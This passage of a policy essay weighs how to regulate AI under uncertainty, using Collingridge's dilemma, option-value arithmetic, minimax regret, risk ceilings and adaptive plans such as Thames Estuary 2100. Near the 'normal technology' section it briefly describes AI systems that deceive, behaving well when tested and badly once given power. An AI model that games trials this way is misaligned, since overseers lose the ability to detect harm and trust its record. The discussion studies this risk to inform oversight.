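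The political scientist Charles Lindblom reached a similar view. *The science of "muddling through"* (Lindblom, 1959) describes an official who has to make a policy on inflation. She tries to keep prices level, keeps one or two other goals in mind, and expects to return to the problem because she will succeed only in part. She does not rank every relevant value and compare every possible policy, including the abolition of prices, as she should in theory. Lindblom thought her approach was often sensible, particularly when groups with different interests each watch for the mistakes that would hurt them.

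Collingridge also wanted officials to avoid buying technology that comes only in very large units, because they cannot adopt it in small steps. Travelwest's *Incrementalism or muddling through* (2020) recounts Lindblom's reply to the worry that small steps are too slow for an urgent problem, which was that a rapid series of small changes can achieve more than an occasional large one. Genus and Stirling accept that this helps but think that problems such as climate change are still hard to handle incrementally.

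Their main complaint is about how others have since used Collingridge's work. They examined writing on "responsible innovation", a movement that encourages researchers and funders to consider the social effects of their work early. Writers in this movement often cite the dilemma as a reason to explore possible futures and consult the public sooner. When they mention his remedy, they tend to reduce it to monitoring and correcting errors, and say much less about choosing technologies that come in small units or keeping alternatives available. They also neglect his explanations of why people fail to correct mistakes they could have corrected. One explanation is that firms competing to improve the same design stop exploring others.

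Genus and Stirling also draw a lesson about accountability. Nobody can hold a company to account today for effects that will appear in 2046, but people can already ask whether its product is open to inspection and whether anyone could reverse the decision to adopt it. Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have power over it, but Genus and Stirling consider it a serious omission that he did not explain how to identify these people or how they would prevail against large companies.

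### Wait, act early or act provisionally

Some people accept the dilemma and conclude that governments should hold back. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), Adam Thierer argues that governments should normally let people experiment with new technologies and deal with problems as they arise, because rules against imagined disasters also prevent unforeseen benefits. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) argues that risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody knows about beforehand, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns. She therefore recommends rules for particular uses of AI and compensation for people after harm occurs, possibly through insurance.

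Compensation works best when a person can show that she suffered a loss and who caused it. It would suit someone who lost money by following a chatbot's false advice, but it would do little for a generation that gradually came to have fewer friends, since no single member could prove what harm AI companions had done her. Insurance is also difficult because insurers usually set premiums from records of past losses, and Howell argues that for AI the relevant outcomes are unknown.

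The case for acting early rests on the harm that may occur during the wait. Henderson thought lead was as serious a threat to public health as infectious disease, according to the European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. McEvoy argued that if governments waited for solid proof, the damage might be irreversible, especially to children's intelligence. He proposed finding the cheapest way to reduce exposure and treating the cost as an insurance premium. If even that was too expensive, people might reasonably accept the danger and spend the money on something else, such as cancer research. This moderate form of precaution is hard to argue with when a cheap measure exists.

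Its weakness is that officials may guard against the wrong danger. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser give the example of early steam trains. The authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the far greater danger of exploding boilers.

Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser think waiting is also a mistake, because society keeps developing around a technology while governments do nothing. But they call the choice between bad rules and dangerous inaction a fallacy, since it implies that governments get only one attempt. Governments can pass a rule now and change it when they know more. They wrote this after the European Commission had announced plans to revise the EU's AI Act before all of it was in force. They admit that revising rules is difficult, because political agreement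 is hard to reach and institutions prefer stability.

A larger difficulty is that Collingridge was worried about how hard technologies are to change, and a government can amend a law quickly without making a technology any easier to change. If everyone comes to depend on a product during five years under a provisional rule, officials who then revise the rule will face the same difficulties as officials who had waited to act. Provisional action therefore answers the dilemma only if the early rule also limits entrenchment. For instance, a government might let schools offer pupils an AI counsellor for three years, on condition that every school keeps its human counsellor. If the results were bad, schools could end the AI service and pupils would still have someone to talk to. The schools would have paid for two services in the meantime, which is the kind of cost Croy had in mind.

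Acting provisionally is therefore the best of the three positions for effects that build up slowly. Howell's approach remains sensible for harms that appear quickly and are easy to trace. Acting strictly from the start is easiest to justify where there is already specific evidence of serious harm, as there was with lead.

### How entrenched is AI?

*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies assumptions about time, knowledge and power that underlie the dilemma. The assumption about time fits AI poorly because AI is at several stages of development at once. Some of its uses are already part of ordinary work while others have barely begun, and some parts of a product can be easy to change while other parts of it are hard to change.

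A company can easily change the behaviour of a model that it runs on its own servers. OpenAI, for example, released an update that made GPT-4o flattering and began withdrawing it within days. But if a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can keep a copy and run it, so the company cannot recall that version even if it releases a better one.

Like Collingridge's power stations, data centres are expensive and take years to build. They are more flexible in one respect, since the same chips can run a safer model as easily as a dangerous one. The investment therefore commits its owners to heavy use of AI more than to any particular design. It could also produce a hedging circle if companies built for a forecast surge in demand and then put AI into every product to fill the capacity.

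Dependence among users is harder to reverse with an update. In February 2023 the company behind Replika, an AI companion, removed erotic role-play. Many users were distressed and felt that their companion had become someone else. A month later the company restored the feature for those who had joined before the change. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in ChatGPT, and so many users protested that it brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. It did not retire the model from ChatGPT until February 2026. Both changes were technically easy, but users' attachment made them hard to carry through. Still, a six-month delay is short compared with the decades it took to phase out leaded petrol.

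Workplaces and schools may become harder to change than the AI they use. If a law firm stops training junior lawyers because AI drafts its contracts, it will eventually have nobody who can judge the drafts or do the work without AI. Updating the software would not restore that expertise, and training new lawyers would take years.

Software updates therefore weaken the claim that late control is costly, but mainly for the behaviour of products that a company still runs, and only if the company wants the change. A firm that fears losing customers to a rival may be tempted to use an update to make an AI companion harder to leave.

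Collingridge's definition also requires that people be able to discover a mistake, and updates don't help them do that. OpenAI learned of the flattery quickly because users could see it in single conversations and posted examples online. A single conversation would not show that a companion was slowly displacing a user's friends. Frequent updates may make this effect harder to find, because users whom researchers follow for several years will have talked to several different versions of the product.

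## Irreversible harm and the value of keeping options open

Collingridge advised people to prefer what is easy to correct, but he did not say how much they should give up for it. Two papers give part of the answer. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when information about the consequences would arrive later. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest.

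They show that even planners who do not mind risk make irreversible choices too often if they replace each uncertain future benefit with its average and pick the option with the highest total. This method leaves out the benefit of deciding later with more information. A planner who spares the forest can wait ten years and build the road only if the news by then is favourable, but she cannot use that news if she builds now.

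### What waiting is worth

Suppose a government must decide whether to allow wide use of an AI companion. Wide use yields 10 in each of two periods. There is also a 0.3 probability that it does permanent harm of 60, which nobody can undo by withdrawing the product later. Allowing it now is worth

20 − 0.3 × 60 = 2

If officials wait, they lose the first period's 10. Suppose they must also decide today whether to allow a launch in the second period. That launch would be worth 10 − 18 = −8, so they would rule it out, and waiting would be worth 0. By this calculation, they should allow the product now.

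But suppose they will learn before the second period begins whether the product is harmful. Then they will launch it only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The difference between 7 and 0 is the quasi-option value, the extra value a reversible choice has because they can use what they learn later.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, warn against confusing the quasi-option value with the net advantage of waiting, which here is 7 − 2 = 5. The quasi-option value is never negative, but the net advantage can be. If the first period of use yielded 16 instead of 10, immediate release would be worth 8 and beat waiting, although the quasi-option value would still be 7. Arrow and Fisher never claimed that irreversibility rules an action out. Fisher and Hanemann also agree with a critic that nobody can estimate the quasi-option value separately and add it to the other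 benefits. An analyst can only get it from a full analysis of the decision, and one who has allowed for later learning has already counted it.

Delay can do permanent damage too. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy may be as irreversible as the harm it prevents. In the example, immediate release would again be the better choice if waiting caused a permanent loss of more than 5, perhaps because some isolated people died before the companion could help them.

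The original result also assumed simple choices, such as whether to build a road. When people can choose how much to build, the effect sometimes fails. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than economists had recognized, but not where people strongly prefer to keep their consumption even over time.

### When the harm shows only in use

The figure of 7 depends on officials learning the truth while nobody uses the product, which Fisher and Hanemann call independent learning. With dependent learning, people find out only by going ahead, as when an oil company drills a well to see whether there is oil. They thought independent learning often described environmental decisions better, since biologists can study a forest's plants without anyone felling the trees.

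Some harms from AI can be studied before a product is released, while others appear only after years of use. A company can test in its own offices whether a model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen, but it cannot learn that way how ten years of AI companions affect friendship. Officials learn nothing about the second kind of harm by delaying release, so the delay has no value.

They could run a trial instead. Suppose that a limited trial takes up the first period and yields 1. If the product is harmful, the trial does 6 of the 60 units of harm. It detects the harm with probability d, and the government allows wide use in the second period if the trial raises no alarm. There are three possible results:

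- The product is safe, and the total is 1 + 10 = 11.
- The product is harmful and the trial detects it, so the total is 1 − 6 = −5.
- The product is harmful and the trial misses it, so the total is 1 + 10 − 60 = −49.

The expected value is therefore

0.7 × 11 + 0.3 × [−5d − 49(1 − d)] = 13.2d − 7

A trial is better than immediate release, which is worth 2, only if d, the chance that the trial would catch the harm, exceeds about 0.68. It is better than never releasing the product only if d exceeds about 0.53. A trial that would catch the harm one time in five is worth −4.4, which is worse than both alternatives. If that trial found no harm, the estimated probability of harm should fall only from 30% to about 26%, yet officials would treat the result as permission to proceed.

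How well it works to act, watch and revise therefore depends on how reliably harm is detected. A company gains little from releasing a product in careful stages if the harm would not show up in the data it collects. (Whether researchers can detect slow social effects is a separate statistical question.) False alarms raise the required detection probability, d, further. If a safe product failed the trial one time in five, the trial's average value would fall by another 1.4, and d would have to exceed about 0.79.

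Detection may also depend on how many people use the product. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that the chance of noticing a harm rises in proportion to the rate of adoption. Faster adoption then brings faster learning, so even a pessimist may favor it if people can reverse it. Suppose a product yields a benefit of 10 per period, has a 50% chance of doing harm of 25 per period, and reveals any harm by the end of the first period. The expected value of the first period is 10 − 12.5 = −2.5. People continue into the second period only if the product is safe, which adds 5 on average. The total is 2.5, so adoption is worthwhile over two periods despite the expected loss in the first.

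Gans finds that when nobody can reverse adoption, an intermediate adoption rate can be best. At that rate, enough people use the product to reveal something about it, but not so many that a bad result is ruinous.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman recommend gradual adoption. They find that faster improvement in a technology can justify slower adoption if the damage it does is large and grows with its productivity. They disagree with Gans mainly because their model assumes that society learns as time passes, however many people use the technology, while his assumes that it learns from use. Neither assumption fits the effect of AI companions on friendship well, because that effect appears only after people have used a companion for years. Observing a million people for a month would not show what a decade of use does to a thousand. This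 weakens Gans's case for speed, since rapid adoption would expose many people long before there was evidence of the effect.

### Choosing without probabilities

The example so far assumes a probability of 0.3, which no official could justify. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that probability estimates for AI catastrophes have no sound basis. In Frank Knight's terms, such catastrophes are uncertainties, not risks. Forecasters' figures often differ by orders of magnitude.

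Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is one method that needs no probabilities. The regret of a choice is the gap between its result and the best result possible in the same circumstances. Officials find the largest regret that each choice could bring and pick the choice with the smallest one. The table applies the method to the product whose harm shows only in use.

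| Choice | Product is safe | Harmful, trial would detect it | Harmful, trial would miss it | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 20 | −40 | −40 | 40 |
| Trial first | 11 | −5 | −49 | 49 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Never releasing the product ranks first because its largest regret is the smallest, at 20, which is the benefit lost if the product was safe. The trial ranks last because it might miss the harm. If it were certain to detect harm, its largest regret would be 9 and it would rank first. Officials who knew the detection rate, d, but not how likely the product was to be harmful, could use d to average the trial's two possible results for a harmful product. The trial would then rank first if d exceeded about 0.66. Officials therefore need to know the detection rate even if they don't estimate the probability of harm.

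The method ignores how likely each outcome is, which is a weakness when people know something about the probabilities. A one-in-a-million disaster counts as much as a probable one. Herman Chernoff raised another objection in 1954, that adding an option nobody would choose can change the ranking of the others. Suppose the trial is certain to detect harm, which makes it the best of the three choices. Now add the option of investing heavily in a remedy for the harm, which gains 30 if the product is harmful and loses 30 if it is safe. The best possible result with a harmful product is now 30, so the largest regret is 35 for the trial and 30 for never releasing. The investment's largest regret is 50, so officials would reject it, but with it on the list they would prefer never releasing the product to running the trial.

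Robust satisficing avoids this problem. Officials set a minimum acceptable result and choose the option that achieves it over the widest range of assumptions, which analysts usually test with computer simulations. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's word for settling on what is good enough. If p is the unknown probability of harm and the trial detects harm nine times in ten, immediate release is worth 20 − 60p and the trial is worth 11 − 20.4p. If officials want an expected value of at least 2, never releasing fails because it always yields 0. Immediate release succeeds if p is no higher than 0.30 and the trial succeeds if p is no higher than 0.44, so the trial is the most robust choice.

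However, the answer depends heavily on the minimum. If officials only want to avoid an expected loss, never releasing succeeds whatever p is. If they insist on at least 12, only immediate release can succeed, and only if p is below about 0.13. The method gives them no way to choose the right minimum, and a company that needs revenue and a parent of a lonely teenager would probably set different ones. Preferring the wider range of probabilities also assumes that the true one has a reasonable chance of lying within it.

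Both methods are still useful when nobody can defend a single forecast, because they show what a choice depends on. Here, minimax regret shows that the case for a trial depends on its detection rate, and robust satisficing requires officials to state what result they would accept.

### When the first error is final

All these calculations assume that a trial does limited damage. If a trial of a harmful system instead does the full 60 at once, it is worth −7 at best, however good the detection is, because the alarm comes after the damage, when stopping the system only ends its remaining benefits. This is the strongest objection to governing AI by trial and error. People can learn from a mistake only if they survive it and can still change course, and an irreversible loss of human control over AI might leave nobody able to do that.

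Trial and error also fails if the technology changes faster than people can correct its problems. The computing power used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that rate, by the time officials finished a two-year review of one generation of models, developers would be using about sixteen times as much computing power to train new ones.

The natural response is a fixed limit that applies before any disaster has shown it was needed. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed barring any leading AI company from running more than a set risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, for example 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors. Such a limit gives officials a definite rule to enforce when a company insists that its next model is probably safe.

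In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) examines what it would take to keep both such a promise and a second one, that the leading company will fall no more than a year behind its normal schedule, so that a rival cannot overtake it. In Gan's scenario, the final model without protection would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. That would take at least 17.2 months, even with all the company's computing power devoted to the research. Development can take up to 30 months (18 at full speed plus the year's delay), so there seems to be enough time.

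But the 17.2 months depends on an assumption about how much protection each month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. If the true figure is less than 57% of the assumed one, no policy can keep both promises. Gan takes most of the other numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgments, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. One policy in the model first devotes all computing power to safety, then follows the normal development schedule, which takes a smaller share of computing power because the company has more chips by then. This policy reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8% at the lowest research productivity that lets it keep both promises. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two.

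A ceiling on risk can also look safer than it is. By the formula Gan uses to combine monthly risks, a company that ran a 1% risk every month for 30 months would have about a 26% chance of causing a catastrophe. Slowing down helps only if researchers use the extra time to make the models safer. Each advance to a stronger model adds danger, and so does each month that a dangerous model is in use. A slower schedule alone doesn't make the advances less dangerous, and it adds months of use.

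So fixed limits, including numbers such as 1%, also rest on guesses rather than measurements. That does not make limits and trials equally risky. Officials can later relax a limit that is too strict, but it would be too late to tighten a loose one after a catastrophe. Quasi-option value again favours starting strict, provided the strict limit does not itself cause something irreversible, such as letting a reckless rival take a permanent lead.

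*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator who caps how far a company may scale up a technology in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. This is a compromise between a fixed limit and letting the company decide. The regulator does not know what the company has privately learned or how much it cares about harm to others. The paper proves that the right cap gives the best guaranteed result across all these possibilities, and that it is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator will never have reason to abandon later. Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), found that policies not designed for the worst case could do extremely badly in it.

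However, the regulator in the model sets the cap using a probability that the technology is dangerous, so the guarantee covers ignorance about the company but not about the technology. The result is still a strong argument for making companies grow in steps that officials can stop, though it is less helpful for a system whose next step might be fatal.

### Is AI a normal technology?

How much of AI needs fixed limits depends on whether its dangers will arrive slowly enough for people to correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor think most will. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning that it may transform society as electricity did, through the same slow process. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference talk, Narayanan recalls that factory owners gained little when they simply replaced their steam engines with electric power. The large gains came when they rearranged whole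 factories and retrained their workers, which took 40 years.

Narayanan and Kapoor also answer the objection about irreversible errors, arguing that organizations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. A robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would be withdrawn for repair long before anyone let it run a factory. They accept that an AI system might behave well in tests and badly once it had power, and that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models. But they regard this as an engineering problem, and one where developers have an advantage because they can examine a system's internal workings.

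In the earlier example's terms, they are relying on d staying high. A system that can recognize a trial and behave well until it ends lowers d, and a more capable system would be better at this. If detection does not improve as fast as deception, a long record of good behaviour will be weak evidence of safety, and the gradual promotion that Narayanan and Kapoor describe will not protect anyone.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known critics reject their slow timetable. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander predicts that AI will begin improving itself in a repeating loop within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will make today's arguments about what AI cannot do irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the main obstacles lie outside the AI, so a better-designed system would not remove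 them. For instance, testing a new medical treatment often takes 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. But they acknowledged that they are more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement is achieved. In 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to it. By July 2026 Narayanan was calling it achievable in the lab, though he still denied that it would automatically lead to superintelligence, so their case now depends more on the outside obstacles.

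Those obstacles slow benefits and job losses more than they slow attacks. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI is changing the labour market slowly but thinks its dangers may justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), concedes that an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to adopt AI.

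Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose broad limits for other reasons. Controls on nuclear weapons work partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, but the methods for building AI are widely known, and freely downloadable models are only months behind the best. A government that tried to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to control more and more research, and the few companies still allowed to do it would become single points of failure. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm from any source, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals defend their computers. They admit that the American government has done little of this. A few months' delay is more useful than they suggest if someone uses it to build those defences, and defences that nobody has funded do not justify going without limits.

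They also doubt that governments can compromise between the two views. Releasing powerful models openly would help defenders and spread power if AI is a normal technology, but might release something uncontrollable if it is not. They therefore recommend starting with measures that help in either case, such as incident reporting, early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. This applies robust satisficing to whole theories of AI. The approach is sound, but it does not settle what to do about a system whose first serious failure might be irreversible. Fixed limits are easiest to defend for such systems and hardest to defend for products such as AI companions, whose harms build up slowly and leave time for correction if someone is monitoring them.

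OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) proposes different policies for two views of AI. If AI is a normal technology, OpenAI thinks ordinary policy should work, and it wants minimal additional regulation for almost all uses of systems roughly as capable as today's. If superintelligence arrives at unprecedented speed, OpenAI expects typical regulation to achieve little and proposes that companies work closely with the governments of several countries. It also says nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to control them. OpenAI sells today's systems, so it has an obvious interest in light regulation of them. It also does not specify who would decide that the first policy no longer applied, or on what evidence.

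## Plans that fix in advance when they will change

Officials can apply robust satisficing to plans that change as well as to single choices. They can ask whether "release the product now, and limit it if users start losing friends" meets a minimum standard under a wider range of assumptions than either releasing it for good or never releasing it. Such a plan has to specify what to measure, what result will prompt a change, and what the change will be. Planners have two well-developed methods for working out these details, both used mainly on environmental problems.

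### Searching for futures that break a plan

In robust decision making, analysts use a computer to look for the conditions under which a plan fails. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) tried this on the question of how hard governments should push over the twenty-first century to make economic growth less polluting, which nobody can settle by forecasting. They used a simple model of population, output and pollution to generate many futures, which differed in how fast economies grew, how fast pollution per unit of output would fall without new policies, and much else.

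The researchers first tested 16 fixed strategies. Each sped up the fall in pollution per unit of output by 0, 1, 2 or 4 percentage points in rich countries, and by one of the same four amounts in poor ones. For every future, they calculated each strategy's regret, which is how far it fell short of the best of the 16. They repeated this with four measures of human welfare, because people disagree about how much weight to give poor countries and the environment.

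The strategy of adding one extra point everywhere did well on a measure of rich countries' welfare, but it failed badly on a measure that covered the whole world and the environment in futures where economies grew faster than they became cleaner. A crash programme did well in those futures but was an overreaction in the ones where the problem would largely have gone away without it. All 16 strategies failed badly across a wide range of futures on at least one measure.

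Lempert and colleagues then allowed the strategies to adapt. Under the most successful, which they called Safety Valve, governments set ten-year targets for pollution and adjust their policies every year to reach them, but ease off if the cost rises too high. It did well in nearly all the futures, though the computer found a few in which it failed. The researchers calculated how likely someone would have to think those few were before another strategy became the better choice, rather than guessing the likelihood themselves.

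The arithmetic is simple. Say a plan beats its rival by 3 units in ordinary futures and loses to it by 27 in the troublesome ones, which have probability q. The plan is better on average when

3(1 − q) > 27q

or when q is below 10%. Officials who cannot agree on a figure for q may still agree that it is less than a tenth. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes the aim as better decisions, not better predictions.

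Simulations probably overstate the advantage of adaptive plans. Simulated governments take measurements and change course on schedule unless the modeller programs them not to, while real governments often do neither. The simulations also include only futures that people have imagined. Lempert and colleagues asked a panel to think of surprises and added these to the model. This helps with outcomes the modellers had overlooked, but not with those that nobody has a concept for.

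### Getting the next policy ready

A government that plans to change its policy also needs a replacement, and *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a method for preparing one. Planners first define success in numbers. They list possible policies and estimate each one's "sell-by date", when it would stop meeting that definition. This date depends on how the future unfolds. They then join the policies into sequences, or pathways, so that another is available when each one expires. Finally, they choose indicators to monitor and triggers for switching, and decide which steps they must take now to keep the later options open.

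The pathways resemble a metro map. Each line is a policy, its terminus is the point where the policy stops working, and the interchanges are the points where people can still switch to another policy.

Haasnoot and colleagues drew up such a map for the IJsselmeer, a large lake that stores fresh water for much of the Netherlands. Their targets for the next century were no floods, no harm to nature and a water shortage no more than about once in ten years. They estimated that the existing system would meet these targets for about 30 years and that improvements would add about 10. After that, engineers could let the lake rise with the sea and raise its dikes to match, or hold it at its present level with large pumps. Either would prevent floods, but choosing the pumps would rule out raising the lake to store more water for droughts. Planners who draw the map can see this conflict before they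 commit to pumps, which helps them find the kind of flexibility Collingridge wanted people to look for.

When an indicator reaches its trigger, officials might make a small correction, protect the plan against an outside threat or take advantage of good news, depending on which indicator it is. They would reassess the whole plan only if its main assumptions had failed.

It is hard to show that planning this way produces better results. Haasnoot and colleagues quote an earlier argument that monitoring one plan cannot prove the value of the method behind it unless a competing plan runs in parallel. They could not run two plans at once for the IJsselmeer, a lake in the Netherlands, so they tested their method on paper.

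### The Thames Estuary

The fullest working example is the plan to protect London and the Thames estuary from flooding. Since 1982 the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river, has closed against storm surges from the North Sea. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the plan in 2012 to cover the period until 2100, although nobody knew how fast the sea would rise.

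Environment Agency staff track ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, and the people and property on the floodplain, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021). They review the indicators every five years and update the plan every ten, as the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* explains. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) notes that some indicators help staff see whether the estuary is changing in ways the planners did not foresee, in which case the planned types of defence may need rethinking.

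Brand and Haigh report that the barrier must close no more than 50 times a year on average, because engineers need time to maintain it. By early 2021 it had closed almost 200 times in nearly 40 years, or about five times a year. Closures will become more frequent as the sea rises, and researchers have built a simulation to estimate how soon the barrier will approach its limit.

The first full review ended in 2023. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists these changes among others:

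| Part of the plan | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for upgrading defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Deadline for choosing what will replace or upgrade the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Options for the barrier | Two favourites | All still open |
| Time allowed for planning downstream upgrades | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Expected loss of tidal habitat | 1,200 hectares | 598 hectares |

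Only some of this came from new knowledge about the sea. Officials had also underestimated by a factor of two or three how long it would take to plan their own upgrades. In The Regulatory Review, Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser argue that regulators should keep improving how they learn as well as what they know, and the Thames review improved both to some extent.

According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023), the agency added a summary of its 15-year monitoring review in August 2026. That month, the IET's *Thames Barrier may need £20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted* relayed a Financial Times report that the barrier might need replacing up to two decades early, at a cost of at least £20 billion. The current plan is to choose an option in 2040 and have it working by 2070. If the deadline moved to 2050 but the decision stayed in 2040, engineers would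 have ten years instead of thirty to get it working.

The reviews have taken place and have changed important dates. This is better evidence than most adaptive plans can offer, but the plan has not yet been tested on an expensive step such as building a new barrier. A trigger for building one achieves little without the money to build it. According to UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group*, the plan's advisers have asked ministers for long-term funding and for the plan to have legal force in planning decisions.

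### What makes a good trigger

Sea level makes a good trigger partly because instruments can measure it and no property developer can alter it to avoid paying for a wall. Harm to friendships is harder to measure, so if a government promises to act when AI companions "damage teenagers' friendships", people will argue about whether this has happened. Officials would do better to name a measurement and a threshold. They might promise to act if two surveys in a row found that teenagers who use companions spent at least 15% fewer hours a week with friends than similar teenagers who do not.

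By that point many friendships would already have suffered. The share of users who talk to a companion for more than three hours a day would probably change sooner, but it is a poorer guide to harm, since some heavy users have plenty of friends. Officials can therefore match the response to the quality of the evidence. A rise in heavy use could trigger a study, and a confirmed loss of time with friends could trigger a limit on the product.

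Companies will look for ways around a trigger. A firm could split its companion into two apps to keep users under three hours a day on each. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025) describes firms that divide AI systems into modules to stay below a regulatory threshold. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (IRGC, 2016), a conference report, records a proposal by Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University that regulators employ "red teams" to find such workarounds before a rule takes effect. It would also help if someone other than the company collected the data.

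Governments can manipulate a review too. In 2012 American regulators set fuel-economy targets for cars up to 2025 and promised to review the later targets by April 2018. The EPA completed its review in January 2017, a week before a new president took office, and kept the targets. The new administration reopened the review and in April 2018 reached the opposite conclusion. Setting a deadline years ahead was not enough to stop either administration from choosing when to decide.

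A trigger also needs a named person who must respond by a set date. An article in JOLT Digest, an online publication of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, proposes removing that step by passing laws now whose provisions would take effect automatically, depending on what AI does. This would prevent delay and make last-minute lobbying pointless. But legislators would have to foresee the effects well enough to write provisions for them, and a false alarm would change the law. A compromise would be a temporary limit that starts automatically and lapses after 90 days unless a named official confirms it.

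Triggers should be able to relax rules as well as tighten them. At the conference, Morgan gave the example of cast metal parts. Regulators required extra metal as a safety margin when engineers understood casting poorly. Engineers now understand it well, but the requirement remains because nothing obliged anyone to remove it. Companies often suspect that a rule described as adaptive will only become stricter, and cases like this give them reason to.

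### Whether the response can arrive in time

Even a well-designed trigger is useless if people cannot respond before the technology becomes entrenched. Counting from the product's release, a response is in time only if

detection lag + decision lag + implementation lag < time to entrenchment

In the earlier example, an AI companion becomes entrenched after four years. Suppose researchers can show the damage after three, officials then need eighteen months to agree on a rule, and the company needs another six months to apply it. The rule takes effect after five years, a year too late.

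With preparation, the response in this case could come in time. If officials had agreed on the trigger and the rule beforehand, they might need only three months to confirm the result, and a company that had already built the limit might need three more. The rule would then take effect after three and a half years. But preparation does not speed up detection, so the response will still be late if detection alone takes more than four years.

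Reviews at fixed intervals can add a further delay. With a review every two years, evidence that arrives at the end of the third year is not reviewed until the end of the fourth. Officials avoid this delay if a trigger can start a review between scheduled dates.

Writers on regulation call this difficulty the pacing problem, which Currie, Leimeister and colleagues (2025) describe as innovation outstripping regulatory capacity. The problem is worse for anything that grows exponentially. A quantity with doubling time T grows by a factor of 2^(L/T) over a total lag of L. If it doubles every 6 months, it will have grown by 2⁴, or sixteenfold, by the time officials on a 24-month cycle act.

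| Total lag | Growth if it doubles every 6 months | Growth if it doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| 12 months | 4 times | 16 times |
| 24 months | 16 times | 256 times |

Even with the yearly reviews that the EU's AI Act requires for some of its provisions, the slower rate would allow fourfold growth between reviews. Regulators can compensate by setting the trigger lower. If a quantity becomes dangerous at 100 and will grow sixteenfold before a response takes effect, the trigger has to be 100/16, or about 6. At that level regulators may have no harm to cite, and the companies that would have to pay for the response will say the danger is remote. AI companies that tie new safeguards to a model's capabilities face the same problem when they decide how early to act.

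The doubling time can change as well. Suppose AI systems take over much of the research into their successors, and a quantity that used to double every 6 months now doubles every 3. A 24-month review cycle set for the earlier pace would then allow 256-fold growth between reviews instead of 16-fold. Officials could instead schedule a review each time the quantity doubles.

They would then depend on the companies' data. A company might show its internal figures to an outside evaluator but refuse to publish them, saying they could help other developers move faster. The public would struggle to check a trigger that relied on such figures.

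A model's social effects, such as those on its users' friendships, do not grow in proportion to the computing power used to train it, and habits take years to form whatever the model. The same agency may therefore need to review what AI systems can do every few months and how they change people's lives every several years.

### How often people carry such plans out

McCray and colleagues accepted five of 32 candidate programmes as planned adaptation. The five, all American, deal with air pollution, aviation safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition. Each keeps the assessment of evidence separate from the decision, and four also involve the National Academies, a scientific body that guards its independence from the government.

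Congress, rather than the agencies, chose these arrangements. It required the air pollution reviews. It also made the accident investigators independent of the transport department in 1975, after cargo doors had failed in flight on some DC-10 aircraft and critics charged that the aviation regulator had resisted the investigators' recommendations. By the time of the survey the investigators had issued well over 10,000 recommendations on all forms of transport, and the authorities had carried out more than 80% of them.

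McCray and colleagues suggest good reasons why agencies are reluctant to review their rules. A rule that may soon change is hard to enforce, a reversal can look weak, and reviewing old rules takes money from writing new ones. More surprisingly, industry and campaigners rarely demand reviews either. The researchers speculate that firms prefer a poor rule they can plan around to one that keeps changing, and that campaigners fear fighting richer opponents over the same rule repeatedly.

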